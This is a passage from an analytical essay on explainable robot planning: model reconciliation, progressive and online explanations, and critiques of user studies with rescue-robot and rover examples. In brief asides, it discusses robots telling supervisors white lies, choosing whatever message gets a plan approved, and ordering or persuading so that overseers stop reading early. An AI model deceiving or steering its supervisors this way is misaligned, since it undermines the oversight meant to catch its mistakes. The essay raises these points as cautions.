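Everything in a minimally complete explanation agrees with the robot's model, but the supervisor may still have false beliefs that matter for another decision. Suppose the supervisor knows that the injured person needs the medical kit within 14 minutes, but the robot doesn't know this. After the monotonic explanation, the supervisor still thinks A takes 12 minutes and lets the robot go. The robot arrives a minute late, although the supervisor could have sent someone in through a window instead.

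Zhang and Zakershahrak use a stricter definition of completeness that would prevent this. It requires the robot's plan to have the same cost in the person's corrected model as in the robot's own model. The robot must then give A's true time, but that makes D look faster, so it must give D's true time as well. The smallest complete explanation under this definition contains all four facts.

Keeping to the truth can also make an explanation longer. The robot could make A look best with one false statement, that A takes 5 minutes, while the shortest truthful explanation needs two corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a system that can contradict its own model could deceive people in this way. They acknowledge the ethical concerns but consider white lies a promising subject for research. Explanations for supervisors must agree with the robot's model, because otherwise the software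 would search for the shortest message that gets the plan approved, whether or not it was true.

### Experiments with out-of-date maps

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) reported the first tests with people. In one experiment, students from one university played a robot at a disaster site. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to show that the plan would work and was the best available. The researchers analysed the answers of 22 people.

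The 12 participants with only these instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, whom the researchers had also asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can produce such explanations on request, but they did not favour them unprompted. The researchers had also shown participants how to explain plans by correcting maps, so the fact that they did so means little. The notes that many participants added are more informative. Some compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

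In the other experiment, 27 people played the supervisor. For each of 12 maps, they saw a robot's plan and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also skip the map without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation. Those who asked for one received the minimal corrections, all the corrections, or a partial set that showed that the plan would work but not always that it was the best.

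A large majority of the people who asked for an explanation then answered correctly. But an answer counted as correct if it followed from the explanation, so someone who received a partial explanation could be marked correct for calling the robot's optimal plan workable but not optimal. The accuracy figures also leave out everyone who did not ask, so they do not show how much the explanations helped. The experiment did not test whether explanations help a supervisor catch a plan that would fail, because every plan in it was workable.

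The theory did worse at predicting when people would want an explanation. When the robot's plan was not the best one on the participant's own map, the participant should have noticed and asked for an explanation, but about 40% of the time they didn't. The scoring can't easily account for this, since asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely reason is people's limited ability to make inferences. A person who hasn't noticed a better route on their map has no reason to question the robot's. About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even though the robot's plan was the best on their own map. The researchers think this was partly because the game encouraged caution and partly because the best plan was hard to work out.

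*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a review of the field, cites such map studies as showing that people understood these explanations and considered them necessary. That fits what participants said, but a robot that explained itself only when asked would have missed many of the cases in which the supervisor's map was misleading.

Later work also questioned whether all corrections are equally useful to people. The same plan can have several minimal explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory. In *Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019), participants preferred corrections about the effects of actions. The search can easily account for such preferences by giving each kind of correction its own weight and looking for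 the set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest set. The original definitions treat an explanation as an unordered set delivered all at once. Later researchers have looked for the best order, or spread the corrections out over time, as in *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019).

### When the robot does not know what the supervisor believes

All these calculations depend on the robot's estimate of the person's model. Suppose the supervisor remembers a 9-minute route through a service tunnel that was bricked up years ago, but the robot's estimate doesn't include this belief. The robot reports that B and C are blocked and treats its explanation as complete, while the supervisor still wonders why it isn't using the tunnel.

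Chakraborti and colleagues reply that rescue teams usually start with a shared model, such as the building's blueprint, so the robot can know which map the supervisor has. That is reasonable for maps, but it does not cover what a supervisor remembers or has heard over the radio. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows what its user believes about the task, because users would find it cumbersome to describe all of those beliefs.

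One solution is a conformant explanation, which works for several possible models of the supervisor. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the supervisor knows that A takes 15 minutes. Reporting only the blockages is enough if the supervisor doesn't know, but fails if they do. Adding D's true time works in both cases. More generally, a monotonic explanation still works for a supervisor who knows more of the facts in the robot's model than the robot assumes. But a conformant explanation may make the supervisor read things they already know, and it doesn't help with the tunnel unless the robot has considered that the supervisor might believe the tunnel exists.

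The robot can also learn what the person believes by talking to them. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, built Persona, a program that estimates a person's beliefs from the arguments they exchange with it. It lists possible combinations of beliefs, usually starts with equal probabilities, and updates them after each argument. In one worked example, eight combinations start at 12.5% each, and two of them fit the program's opening argument. The person rates their confidence in that argument at 60%. Persona converts this to a probability of 67%, because people's confidence tends to understate high probabilities and overstate low ones. It then gives the two matching combinations 33.5% each and the other six 5.5% each. When the person replies with a counterargument that has a probability of 90%, the two combinations that fit it rise to 45% each.

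Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people to argue with a simulated assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event, and analysed data from 184 of them. In each of four or five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument, chose a counterargument from three options and ranked four views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to predict each new ranking, and did better than two older methods.

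Adjusting for how each person expresses confidence helped less than the basic method of updating probabilities did. The adjusted version predicted rankings better than the basic one in rounds two to four, but by round five the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The adjusted version was also no better at estimating which arguments people believed.

The experiment was easier than a real conversation because participants could only choose arguments that the researchers had written, so no one could bring up anything like the forgotten tunnel. Four rounds of argument would also take far longer than the half-minute the rescue supervisor has, though the robot could learn some of the supervisor's beliefs in a briefing beforehand. Tang and colleagues leave planning with these estimates to later work. They also plan to use the estimates to make arguments more persuasive, which would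 be dangerous in a system whose supervisor is supposed to catch its mistakes.

A robot can sometimes explain its plan without a model of the supervisor's beliefs if the supervisor asks the right question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question into a constraint on the planning problem. If the supervisor asks "why not D?", the software plans again with D required, and can then report that D takes 20 minutes and A takes 15. If the supervisor asks about the tunnel, the software finds that no plan can use it. This method only helps supervisors who ask, and in the map experiment people often did not ask when they should have.

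The assistive-robotics paper also avoids representing the person's beliefs explicitly. It aims to resolve every difference between what the robot and the person know, such as which objects are in the room, even if the difference doesn't affect whether the plan is optimal. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the robot and the person should each be able to correct the other. The person can interrupt the robot, or the robot can start a conversation when the person does something unexpected, and a language model handles the dialogue. This suits supervision better than the original method, in which the robot treats its own model as correct. For example, a supervisor who has just heard that the basement is flooded could correct the robot's map before the robot chose a route through the water.

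### When the supervisor cannot work out the best plan

Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the supervisor, once corrected, can find the optimal plan as well as the software can. That is plausible with four routes and one number for each. But with nine routes of a dozen segments each, the supervisor could receive a complete explanation and still be unable to tell which route was best, even if the software had estimated their beliefs perfectly.

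Research on how people plan gives good reason to doubt the assumption. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) reports experiments in which people planned with a simplified version of a task, balancing its complexity against its usefulness. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, argue that people cannot simulate a complex environment in full and instead build the simplified version as they go. In this account, people imagine the next steps, look where those steps lead and add only the objects that seem to matter. A computer model that works this way matched people's behaviour better than alternative models did, both in planning on a grid and in reasoning about physical objects.

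This kind of planning often works well, and the computer model made useful predictions from only a small subset of the objects. But correcting a belief may then not change the plan a person has in mind. A supervisor picturing the robot on route A may never compare it with D, and will then have little use for D's true time. Zakershahrak and colleagues also found that people revise their plans during an explanation of a complex task, rather than waiting until the end, so they may have to plan again after each correction.

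Chakraborti and colleagues suggest allowing for less capable planners by considering several good plans the person might come up with, instead of assuming they will find the best one. In the four-route example, the minimally complete explanation leaves A only 2 minutes ahead of D. A supervisor adding up segments in a hurry could easily make an error of that size. Giving D's true time widens the gap to 8 minutes, so the monotonic explanation also allows more room for mistakes.

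The robot could also compare the routes itself and report the result, as some participants did in their notes on the map experiment. If it reports that "B and C are blocked, and D takes 20 minutes compared with 15 for A", the supervisor has almost nothing to work out. The supervisor then has to trust the robot's arithmetic, but checking two totals takes much less effort than finding the best of nine routes.

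Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler* (reprinted as an abstract in 2025), simplify the planning model to bridge the difference in reasoning ability. They apply this to planning problems where actions have uncertain outcomes, and test it in simulations and user studies. The rescue robot could do something similar by adding up each route's dozen segments into one total and dropping every route that is slower than another open one on all its segments. The supervisor would have fewer numbers to compare, and the best route would stay the same.

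## Choosing the order in which facts are given

Model reconciliation determines which facts a robot should give its supervisor, but not their order. The order matters because people start drawing conclusions before an explanation is over, as the supervisor did with the 300-line log. Progressive explanation, which Zhang and Zakershahrak proposed in 2019, chooses both the facts and their order.

### Effort as a sum of changes to the plan

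The method assumes that a listener has a plan in mind, revises it after every fact, and works harder the more the plan changes. Let Mᵢ be the listener's model of the task after i facts, so that M₀ is the model before the explanation. The effort of taking in the i-th fact, ρᵢ, is a distance between the best plan under Mᵢ₋₁ and the best plan under Mᵢ. The total effort for n facts is ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ. An explanation is complete if the robot's plan is the best plan under Mₙ. A progressive explanation is a complete explanation with its facts in the order that minimizes the total effort.

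Zhang and Zakershahrak offer four ways to measure the distance:

- The change in cost is the amount by which the best plan becomes cheaper or dearer.
- The squared change in cost counts one jump of 4 as 16 but four steps of 1 as only 4, so it is lowest when the changes are small and even.
- The edit distance is the smallest number of actions that the listener must add, remove or replace to turn the old plan into the new one.
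- The squared edit distance penalises large rewrites more heavily than small ones.

They included the edit distances because a listener may care less about a plan's cost than about how much of it needs reworking. In one of their examples, the listener's path across a grid is blocked, and the listener doesn't know that two obstacles are gone. Learning that either one is gone would open a path. If the robot goes by edit distance, it should mention the obstacle whose removal lets the listener keep most of the original path.

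None of these measures came from experiments on mental effort. Zhang and Zakershahrak chose them because they seemed connected to it.

### Amy, Monica and the closed shops

In an example about two friends, Amy suggests going to the outlet shops. Monica says that she has her car, then that the rain has stopped, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. "You are telling me now!" says Amy, and Monica suggests the park instead.

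In Amy's model, shopping costs 5 and the park costs 10. With a car and good weather, shopping costs 1 and the park costs 9. Shopping is impossible on a holiday. Zhang and Zakershahrak don't give the costs with a car but without good weather, so I assume that a car or good weather alone brings the cost halfway down, to 3 for shopping and 9.5 for the park.

| Order of the facts | Cost of Amy's best plan | Total change | Total squared change |
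|---|---|---|---|
| Car, rain, holiday | 5 → 3 → 1 → 9 | 12 | 72 |
| Car, holiday, rain | 5 → 3 → 9.5 → 9 | 9 | 46.5 |
| Holiday, car, rain | 5 → 10 → 9.5 → 9 | 6 | 25.5 |

Monica's order first makes Amy's day look better by 4 and then worse by 8, for a total change of 12. With the holiday first, the cost rises by 5 and then falls by 1, for a total change of 6. These totals don't depend on the halfway assumption, as long as the missing costs lie in between.

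The edit distance is the same for all three orders because each of Amy's plans is a single action, and she swaps shopping for the park exactly once, no matter when the bad news comes. So only the cost measures reflect her annoyance at losing a plan that had become increasingly attractive.

Monica could also have mentioned only the holiday. The park would then be Amy's best plan, and the total change would be 5. Zhang and Zakershahrak require all three facts because their stricter definition of completeness means Amy must also end up with the right cost for the park. In this example, leaving out two facts works slightly better than putting all three in the best order.

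### The same measures in the collapsed building

The measures can disagree about the best order, as with the rescue robot's four routes. The robot is taking A and has four corrections to give the supervisor, who initially believes that A takes 12 minutes, B takes 8, C takes 10 and D takes 14. The table shows how the supervisor responds to three of the possible orders, with each switch of route counted as one edit.

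| Order of the facts | Route the supervisor expects | Best time | Total squared change | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B blocked, C blocked, A takes 15, D takes 20 | B → C → A → D → A | 8 → 10 → 12 → 14 → 15 | 13 | 4 |
| B blocked, C blocked, D takes 20, A takes 15 | B → C → A → A → A | 8 → 10 → 12 → 12 → 15 | 17 | 2 |
| C blocked, D takes 20, A takes 15, B blocked | B → B → B → B → A | 8 → 8 → 8 → 8 → 15 | 49 | 1 |

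Each fact makes a route slower or closes it, so the best time can only rise, and every order gives the same total change of 7 minutes. The plain change in time therefore doesn't help in choosing an order. The squared change is lowest for the order that takes the supervisor through all four routes and keeps them expecting D until the end. The edit distance is lowest when the fact about B comes last.

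That last order would be a poor choice for someone with half a minute. If the supervisor stops reading after three facts, they still expect the robot to take B. Even if they read to the end, they have to remember three facts that seemed irrelevant to the plan when they read them, which the edit distance counts as no effort. The order in the middle row looks more useful, though none of the four measures singles it out. With that order, the supervisor settles on A after two facts and has no reason to switch.

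### An estimate that can be too high

Ten facts can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so the software can't score them all. It uses A*, a standard search method that builds up many partial explanations and always extends the most promising one. It ranks them by adding the effort so far to an estimate of the effort still to come. A* is guaranteed to find the lowest total only if that estimate is never too high.

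When effort is measured as the plain change in cost, the estimate of remaining effort is the gap between the current best cost and the final one. This never overestimates, because the remaining steps have to cover at least that gap. When effort is measured as the squared change, Zhang and Zakershahrak use half the square of the gap. They present a proof that this never overestimates, but it can. If the gap is 4 and the remaining facts close it in four steps of 1, the estimate is ½ × 4² = 8, while the true remaining effort is 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 4.

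The proof relies on the inequality a₁² + … + aₙ² ≤ ½(a₁ + … + aₙ)². It fails even for a single step, and a safe estimate would need the inequality to point the other way. Turned round, it holds only when there are one or two steps. The version that holds for any number of steps is

a₁² + … + aₙ² ≥ (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / n.

Dividing the squared gap by the number of remaining steps therefore gives a valid estimate. In this example the estimate is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, which is exactly right. If the number of facts still needed is unknown, the software can divide by the number of differences left between the two models instead. This lowers the estimate and slows the search, but the estimate remains valid.

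The mistake can lead the search to the wrong answer. Suppose one explanation closes a gap of 6 in six steps of 1, so its squared steps total 6, and another closes it in three steps of 2, for a total of 12. After one step, the estimated total for the better explanation is 1 + ½ × 5² = 13.5. The search therefore finishes the worse one at 12 and stops without returning to the better one. The estimate for squared edit distance has the same fault.

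Zhang and Zakershahrak used the squared change in cost for their tests, so some of the orders they found may not have been the best. The tests involved a simulated planetary rover that collects samples and takes pictures. Each of the 75 statements about its actions had a 10% chance of being missing from the listener's model. Over ten runs on one problem, the total squared change averaged 83.0 for progressive explanations and 97.0 for the shortest complete ones. On another problem, the averages were 33.5 and 33.9. Progressive explanations had a lower total in 6 of the 20 runs and the same total in the rest. They were almost as short as the shortest complete explanations, but took about five times as long to find.

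Most of the explanations had three facts or fewer, which left little to reorder. Oddly, the software set the plan cost to 0 when the listener's model contained no workable plan, so learning that the task was possible could count as a great deal of effort. Since no people took part, the tests could show only that the software lowers its own measure of effort.

### Learning the measure from people

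Zakershahrak and colleagues replaced the hand-picked measures with one learned from people's explanations. They treated explaining as a series of moves, in which each fact changes the listener's model of the task. The score of a move is a weighted sum of its features, and the software learns the weights. Some features describe how much the listener's plan changes: the change in its cost, the edit distance between the old and new plans, and how many times each action appears in each plan. Others are specific to the task, such as where a danger lies on the map.

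The software does this by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's choices to the scores that would explain them. The maximum-entropy version used here assumes that people usually choose high-scoring orders but sometimes choose others. The probability of an order is proportional to e raised to the power of its total score. With only two possible orders, scoring 2 and 1, people would choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The software compares the features of people's explanations with those it would expect under the current weights. It raises a feature's weight if people's explanations contain more of that feature than expected, and lowers the weight if they contain less. It repeats this until the two match as closely as possible, then searches for the best order in new situations.

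The paper is inconsistent about which order is best. It defines a progressive explanation as one that minimises the sum of the distances, but the search that produces it maximises the same sum. The published weights on plan changes are also positive, so the formulas, taken literally, would mean that people favour orders that change the plan more. Zakershahrak and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, and they plot one case in which the learned order changes the plan more smoothly than the alternatives. The weights are better read as evidence that plan changes are related to the order people choose, not as evidence of the direction of that relationship.

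### The scavenger hunt

In their first experiment, an earthquake has damaged an office building, and each participant has to explain the situation to someone trapped inside. Each scenario used a few of ten possible changes to the building, such as a power cut or a fire blocking a door. The researchers recruited 122 people online and kept 93 responses, 66 for learning the weights and 27 for testing them in three new scenarios. The learned order matched 23 of the 27 test responses.

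That is a good result for predicting how people explain, but it does not show that anybody understood those explanations better. The study also had no simpler method for comparison. Zakershahrak and colleagues also noted that people may mention a fire before a computer passcode simply because fires are alarming, so they made all the facts in their next experiment the same kind.

### The escape room

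The new setting was a maze representing a damaged nuclear plant. Someone inside must get out by the fastest safe route, and any of seven marked places may have become dangerous. A person outside knows which places are dangerous but can report only one at a time. The researchers learned the weights from 21 people who played the person outside. New participants then played the person inside and received the facts in the learned order, in random order, or in order of distance from the starting point. They had four minutes to finish and then filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

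| | Learned order | Random order | Distance order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses kept | 27 | 48 | 12 |
| Correct plans | 26 (96.3%) | 41 (85.4%) | 8 (66.7%) |
| Weighted workload | 41.9 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Plain average of four scales | 47.9 | 54.5 | 59.5 |

The learned order did better on both accuracy and workload, but the evidence for better accuracy is weak. If order made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 26 of 27 and 41 of 48 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25). The gap between the learned order and the distance order is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02), but only 12 people received the distance order.

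The missing responses are a bigger worry. The researchers recruited 163 people and kept 87, dropping those who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. They don't report how many people began in each group. If each group began with about 54 people, the results include 48 of those given the random order but only 12 of those given the distance order. The people who struggled most were the most likely to run out of time, so leaving them out could hide the difference the experiment was looking for, or distort it in either direction.

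The workload result is stronger, and Zakershahrak and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. They describe the weighting as equal in a later version of the paper, but equal weights on the four scales they report, leaving out performance as they did, give the plain averages in the table's last row. The advantage over random order is then 6.6 points instead of 10.5. The later version also leaves out the scavenger hunt and describes the distance order differently, as one learned from the positions of the dangers alone.

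The learned weights don't fit the Amy and Monica example well. The two measures of how many actions change had weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the change in cost had a weight of 0.04. Zakershahrak and colleagues attribute this to the maze's simple costs. That may be right, but the original case for progressive explanation relied on costs, and the number of changed actions can't distinguish Monica's order from the better one. They also use the weights as evidence that people replan during an explanation, but the weights come from people giving explanations, so they show at most how explainers expect a listener to think.

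The paper's first author later used the method as a point of comparison in *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020). The study again used an earthquake scenario, and participants judged whether a robot was doing what they expected. The researchers had inserted three random actions into 36, but people given progressive explanations questioned about seven on average. Progressive explanation scored 77.5% for plan accuracy, below a method that spread the facts out over time (86.6%) and one that grouped them under broader headings (94.4%). Progressive explanations contained nine items on average and grouped ones about four, and a good order may not make up for the extra items.

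### Orders that help most people

Research on reasoning also suggests that order matters, at least when facts have to fit together. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes an experiment in which people worked out the arrangement of four objects from three statements. When each statement shared an object with the one before ("A is left of B", "B is left of C", "C is left of D"), people made errors about 40% of the time, compared with 50% when the first two statements had no object in common. In the second case, people have to keep two separate fragments in mind until the third statement joins them. A later study replicated the effect.

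*What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* cites other studies that found no difference between continuous and discontinuous statements. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because people can connect the statements in the paper's example of a discontinuous pair at once. The example is "Bob is to the left of Joe" followed by "Rick is to the right of Joe", and both statements mention Joe. The paper also reports earlier work in which problems were easier if the statement that decided the answer came before an irrelevant one, because people then had only one arrangement to imagine. For the rescue robot, that supports starting with the strain on the corridor floor.

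Order seems to matter much less when the items can stand alone. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants judged news using two explanations, one about the content and one about its social context. Neither the order of the explanations nor the accuracy of the first significantly affected how people revised their decisions. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) varied when a model's correct and incorrect explanations appeared within a session, and found at best a limited effect on people's feedback and their agreement with the model. One possible exception matters for supervision. A run of early failures may have made people rely less on the model in difficult cases, but there was no sign in their ratings of its accuracy or their trust in it that they had noticed.

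Going from simple to complex does not always help. A user study in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave people demonstrations of a robot's behaviour that introduced its priorities gradually. This had no detectable effect on learning. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, instead tested people along the way and chose further demonstrations to suit what each person had understood. The gap between people's test answers and the best possible answers was 43% smaller than with a baseline method. The adaptive method changed which demonstrations people saw as well as their order, so the improvement can't be attributed to order alone.

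### Orders that suit one person

A preset sequence may fail because people need different sequences. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, taught software to choose the next step of a Sudoku explanation for each of 30 people. Each step fills in one cell and gives the facts and rules that justify it, so choosing the steps also sets the order in which the cells are filled in. The shortest step isn't always the easiest to follow. In one of their examples, a step with eight facts and one rule is easier than one with four facts and three rules.

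The software showed people two steps at a time and asked which they preferred. After each choice, it increased the penalty on whatever the rejected step had more of, such as facts from other rows. After 10 choices, people still preferred the shortest steps more often than the learned ones. After 30, they preferred the learned steps about 71% of the time. But Foschini and colleagues did not try one person's learned penalties on another, so the software may have learned tastes that nearly all Sudoku players share. The researchers also measured only preference, not understanding.

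Munduku and Negre (2026) ran the missing comparison and tested comprehension in *Learning from How Users Interpret*. They had 122 people write freely about four everyday offers, including a phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Each offer came with six pieces of information, on price, access, what was included, the expected experience, availability, and conditions of use. Software estimated which pieces each person drew on, how prominent each piece was in their writing, and which ones they mentioned together.

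The ordering rule put the kinds of information most prominent in the person's writing first, then placed the two most often mentioned together side by side. For example, someone whose initial order began with price and ended with access, but who tended to discuss those two together, would read about access straight after price. The second step changed only 28 of the 122 orders, so most orders simply started with what the person usually wrote about most.

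Participants then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each had six short sentences with fixed wording. Each participant saw one recommendation in their own order, one in another participant's order, one in an order built from everybody else's writing, and one in an order that a language model chose. The model was Mistral 7B, which is small and fairly old, and its input was the participant's profile and the sentences. When participants finished reading, the sentences disappeared and two multiple-choice questions followed, one about a single fact and one that required combining facts.

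| Order of the sentences | All questions correct | Single fact | Combining facts | "I understood" | "A lot of mental effort" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 23.0% |
| Another person's | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Everybody else's combined | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 36.1% |
| Language model's | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 36.1% |

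People understood the facts better in their own order than in any of the others, by far more than chance would explain. Longer reading does not account for this, since the median reading time was 38 seconds with their own order and 40 to 42 seconds with the others. The difference in mental effort was not statistically reliable once Munduku and Negre allowed for the number of tests they had run. In the escape room, by contrast, the learned order clearly lowered reported workload but may not have improved accuracy.

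A gain of about 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read at their own pace. The sentences were gone by the time the questions appeared, so part of the gain may come from people remembering more when a text starts with what interests them. The published results don't separate questions about early sentences from questions about late ones, which would help to settle this. Munduku and Negre also recruited participants through lecture halls, social media and a group for doctoral students. The advantage did not appear for the concert, where the language model's order led to 78.3% correct answers and the person's own order to 73.4%.

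The combined order did no better than another person's order. The study included no random order, but another person's order is a reasonable substitute for one, so this result counts against there being a single good order for facts of this kind.

### When a shared order is enough

The evidence that people share an order and the evidence that each person has their own mostly concern different kinds of explanation. In the escape room and the reasoning experiments, each fact changes what the others imply. If a danger closes the route someone was about to take, where it makes sense to mention it depends on the map, which is the same for everyone. The scavenger hunt also suggests that people share an order. If the software produced one best order for each test scenario, as its search is designed to do, it could match 23 of 27 people only because most of them had chosen the same order.

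A concert's price and starting time don't depend on each other in this way. The reader has to weigh them, and people differ in what they weigh first. *Explainable recommendation* describes design sessions in which participants asked to control the order for this reason. One wanted to see a patient's age, smoking habits and history before anything else. Letting supervisors set the order would be much simpler than inferring it from their writing, though Munduku and Negre did not compare the two.

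Ordering facts by a supervisor's habits can also put the most important one last. The rescue supervisor had never heard of the strain sensor, so their past writing wouldn't mention it, and Munduku and Negre's rule would put the strain reading last. An order based on habit suits routine decisions, where the important facts are usually the same. When a robot does something its supervisor doesn't expect, the reason is more likely to be something the supervisor doesn't normally think about. The robot could give that reason first and order the remaining facts to suit the supervisor, but none of these studies tested this.

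Changing the order of the facts doesn't make any of them less true. It could still affect what a supervisor approves, for instance if the reassuring facts came first and the supervisor stopped reading there. In Munduku and Negre's study, people understood a recommendation better when it came in their own order, but were no more likely to accept it. However, they had unlimited time to read, and the recommendations contained no mistakes to catch.

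## Choosing when to explain and adapting to the supervisor's attention

A robot can also spread its facts out over time so that the supervisor never has to take them all in at once. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) proposed doing this "online", meaning while the robot carries out its plan.

In their example, a voice assistant helps a man called Mark get ready for work. He has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime, there are no coffee beans, and his car has broken down. The assistant mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee, the meeting when he is about to cook breakfast, and the car only when he needs to call a taxi.

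### When the robot has to speak

The method divides the corrections used in model reconciliation into parts e₁, e₂, and so on, and gives the person part eₖ just before the robot takes action number tₖ. The basic version, called plan-prefix matching, requires that for every k, the plan the person expects after receiving the parts before eₖ has the same first tₖ − 1 actions as the robot's plan.

The robot can stay silent as long as the person would expect its actions, but it must speak before the first one they would not expect. After the last part of the explanation, the person expects the robot's whole plan.

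A fact that explains one action can make an earlier one look wrong. Suppose the supervisor expects the rescue robot to load the large medical kit and take the corridor. The robot loads the large kit, which needs no explanation at that point, but then turns towards the loading bay and reports that the corridor floor is weak. The supervisor now agrees with the route, but thinks that the small kit would have been better for such a long trip. To prevent this, the robot also has to report that the small kit has no dressings left.

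An exact search for the parts of an explanation works backwards from the robot's own model. The software finds the first action that would surprise the person, then looks for the largest set of corrections it can safely hold back. A set is safe to hold back if the person will still agree with the plan up to that action no matter which of its corrections the robot reveals later. The remaining corrections go into the first part, and the software repeats the process for the next surprise.

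This search is slow, so Zakershahrak and colleagues used a faster one. It picks the fewest corrections needed to explain the next surprising action, and backtracks if a later part of the explanation interferes with an earlier one. Because it can backtrack, the software has to work out every part before the robot sets off. A robot that changes its plan on the way would need a new schedule of explanations.

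Two variants relax the condition:

- Next-action matching requires only that the person would expect the coming action. It assumes that a busy person does not look back, so the robot can mention the weak floor and say nothing about the kits.
- Any-prefix matching allows for ties. If several plans look equally good to the person, only one of them has to start the way the robot's plan does. The software finds the cost of the best plan, then the cost of the best plan that begins with the robot's actions. If the two costs are equal, the robot can stay silent.

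### What the simulations and the rover study found

Zakershahrak and colleagues first compared the variants with the shortest complete explanation, given all at once, on ten standard planning problems, five involving a planetary rover and five a robot bartender. The table's middle column gives the range over the ten problems, and the other columns give averages.

| Method | Facts in total | Facts per part | Computing time |
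|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.8 | – | 134 seconds |
| Plan prefix | 5.0 | 1.0–1.7 | 39 seconds |
| Next action | 6.3 | 1.0–1.4 | 55 seconds |
| Any prefix | 3.1 | 1.0–1.5 | 20 seconds |

The online methods gave people one or two facts at a time. Next-action matching needed more facts overall, all of them for the rover.

The total for any-prefix matching is suspiciously low. By the end of each explanation, the robot's plan is one of the best in the person's model, so the explanation is complete and should be no shorter than the baseline. Yet this method used fewer facts on all ten problems. The software apparently applied a stricter test to the baseline, adding facts until the planner returned exactly the robot's plan, which made the baseline longer than necessary.

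In the study with people, participants supervised a simulated Mars rover that collected samples and took pictures. The researchers had not told them that the rover's storage and memory were limited, or that it had to calibrate its camera on each target. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while solving three spatial puzzles, which kept them busy. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had inserted. To test whether splitting an explanation helps regardless of timing, the researchers gave one group the baseline explanation in random pieces, spread evenly over the task.

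| Explanation | People kept | Accuracy | Actions questioned (2 were wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pieces | 19 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| All at once | 19 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Plan prefix | 20 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Next action | 18 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Any prefix | 18 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

All three online methods beat both baselines, and the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance. Giving an explanation in random pieces worked less well than giving it all at once, so splitting an explanation can do harm if the pieces come at the wrong moments. People also reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire with the online methods.

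We can learn little from these results about how well supervisors catch mistakes, however, because the researchers dropped anyone who failed to identify the two inserted actions. Each group of 30 lost between 10 and 12 people, so how the rover explained itself seems to have made almost no difference to whether supervisors caught its errors. (The published accuracies are slightly too low for people who all caught both errors, so the filter may have let through some who caught only one.) The online methods mainly reduced false alarms, which is useful, but supervisors are still a poor safeguard if a third of them miss errors. Zakershahrak and colleagues take the reduction in false alarms as a sign of greater trust in the robot.

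### Objecting before it is too late

Mark's assistant knows from the start that his car has broken down, but it doesn't tell him until he has had his coffee, cooked breakfast and packed a lunch. If he had known when he woke up, he might have skipped breakfast and caught a bus, or asked to join the meeting by phone.

A rescue supervisor could lose more from a late explanation. If the injured person needs the kit within 14 minutes and the robot's route takes 15, the supervisor should hear this before the robot leaves. Each turn may look reasonable even though the whole route takes too long. If the explanation comes just before the robot enters a passage too narrow to turn round in, the supervisor has only seconds to object, and an explanation after that is useless. Participants in the rover study could call an action questionable but could not choose a different plan, so the study could not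 measure this loss.

People can judge a whole plan from a short explanation if it includes the plan's main tradeoffs. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes an experiment in which 99 people saw a robot's route through a building. Each had a set of priorities for travel time, safety and not intruding on people's offices, and had to decide whether the route was the best one for those priorities. Half also saw what the robot had given up by choosing its route. In one example, a different route would have taken 4 minutes instead of 5, but would have raised the expected number of collisions from 0.2 to 0.4 and been very intrusive. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with this information. Without it, people tended to agree with the robot even when its priorities differed from theirs.

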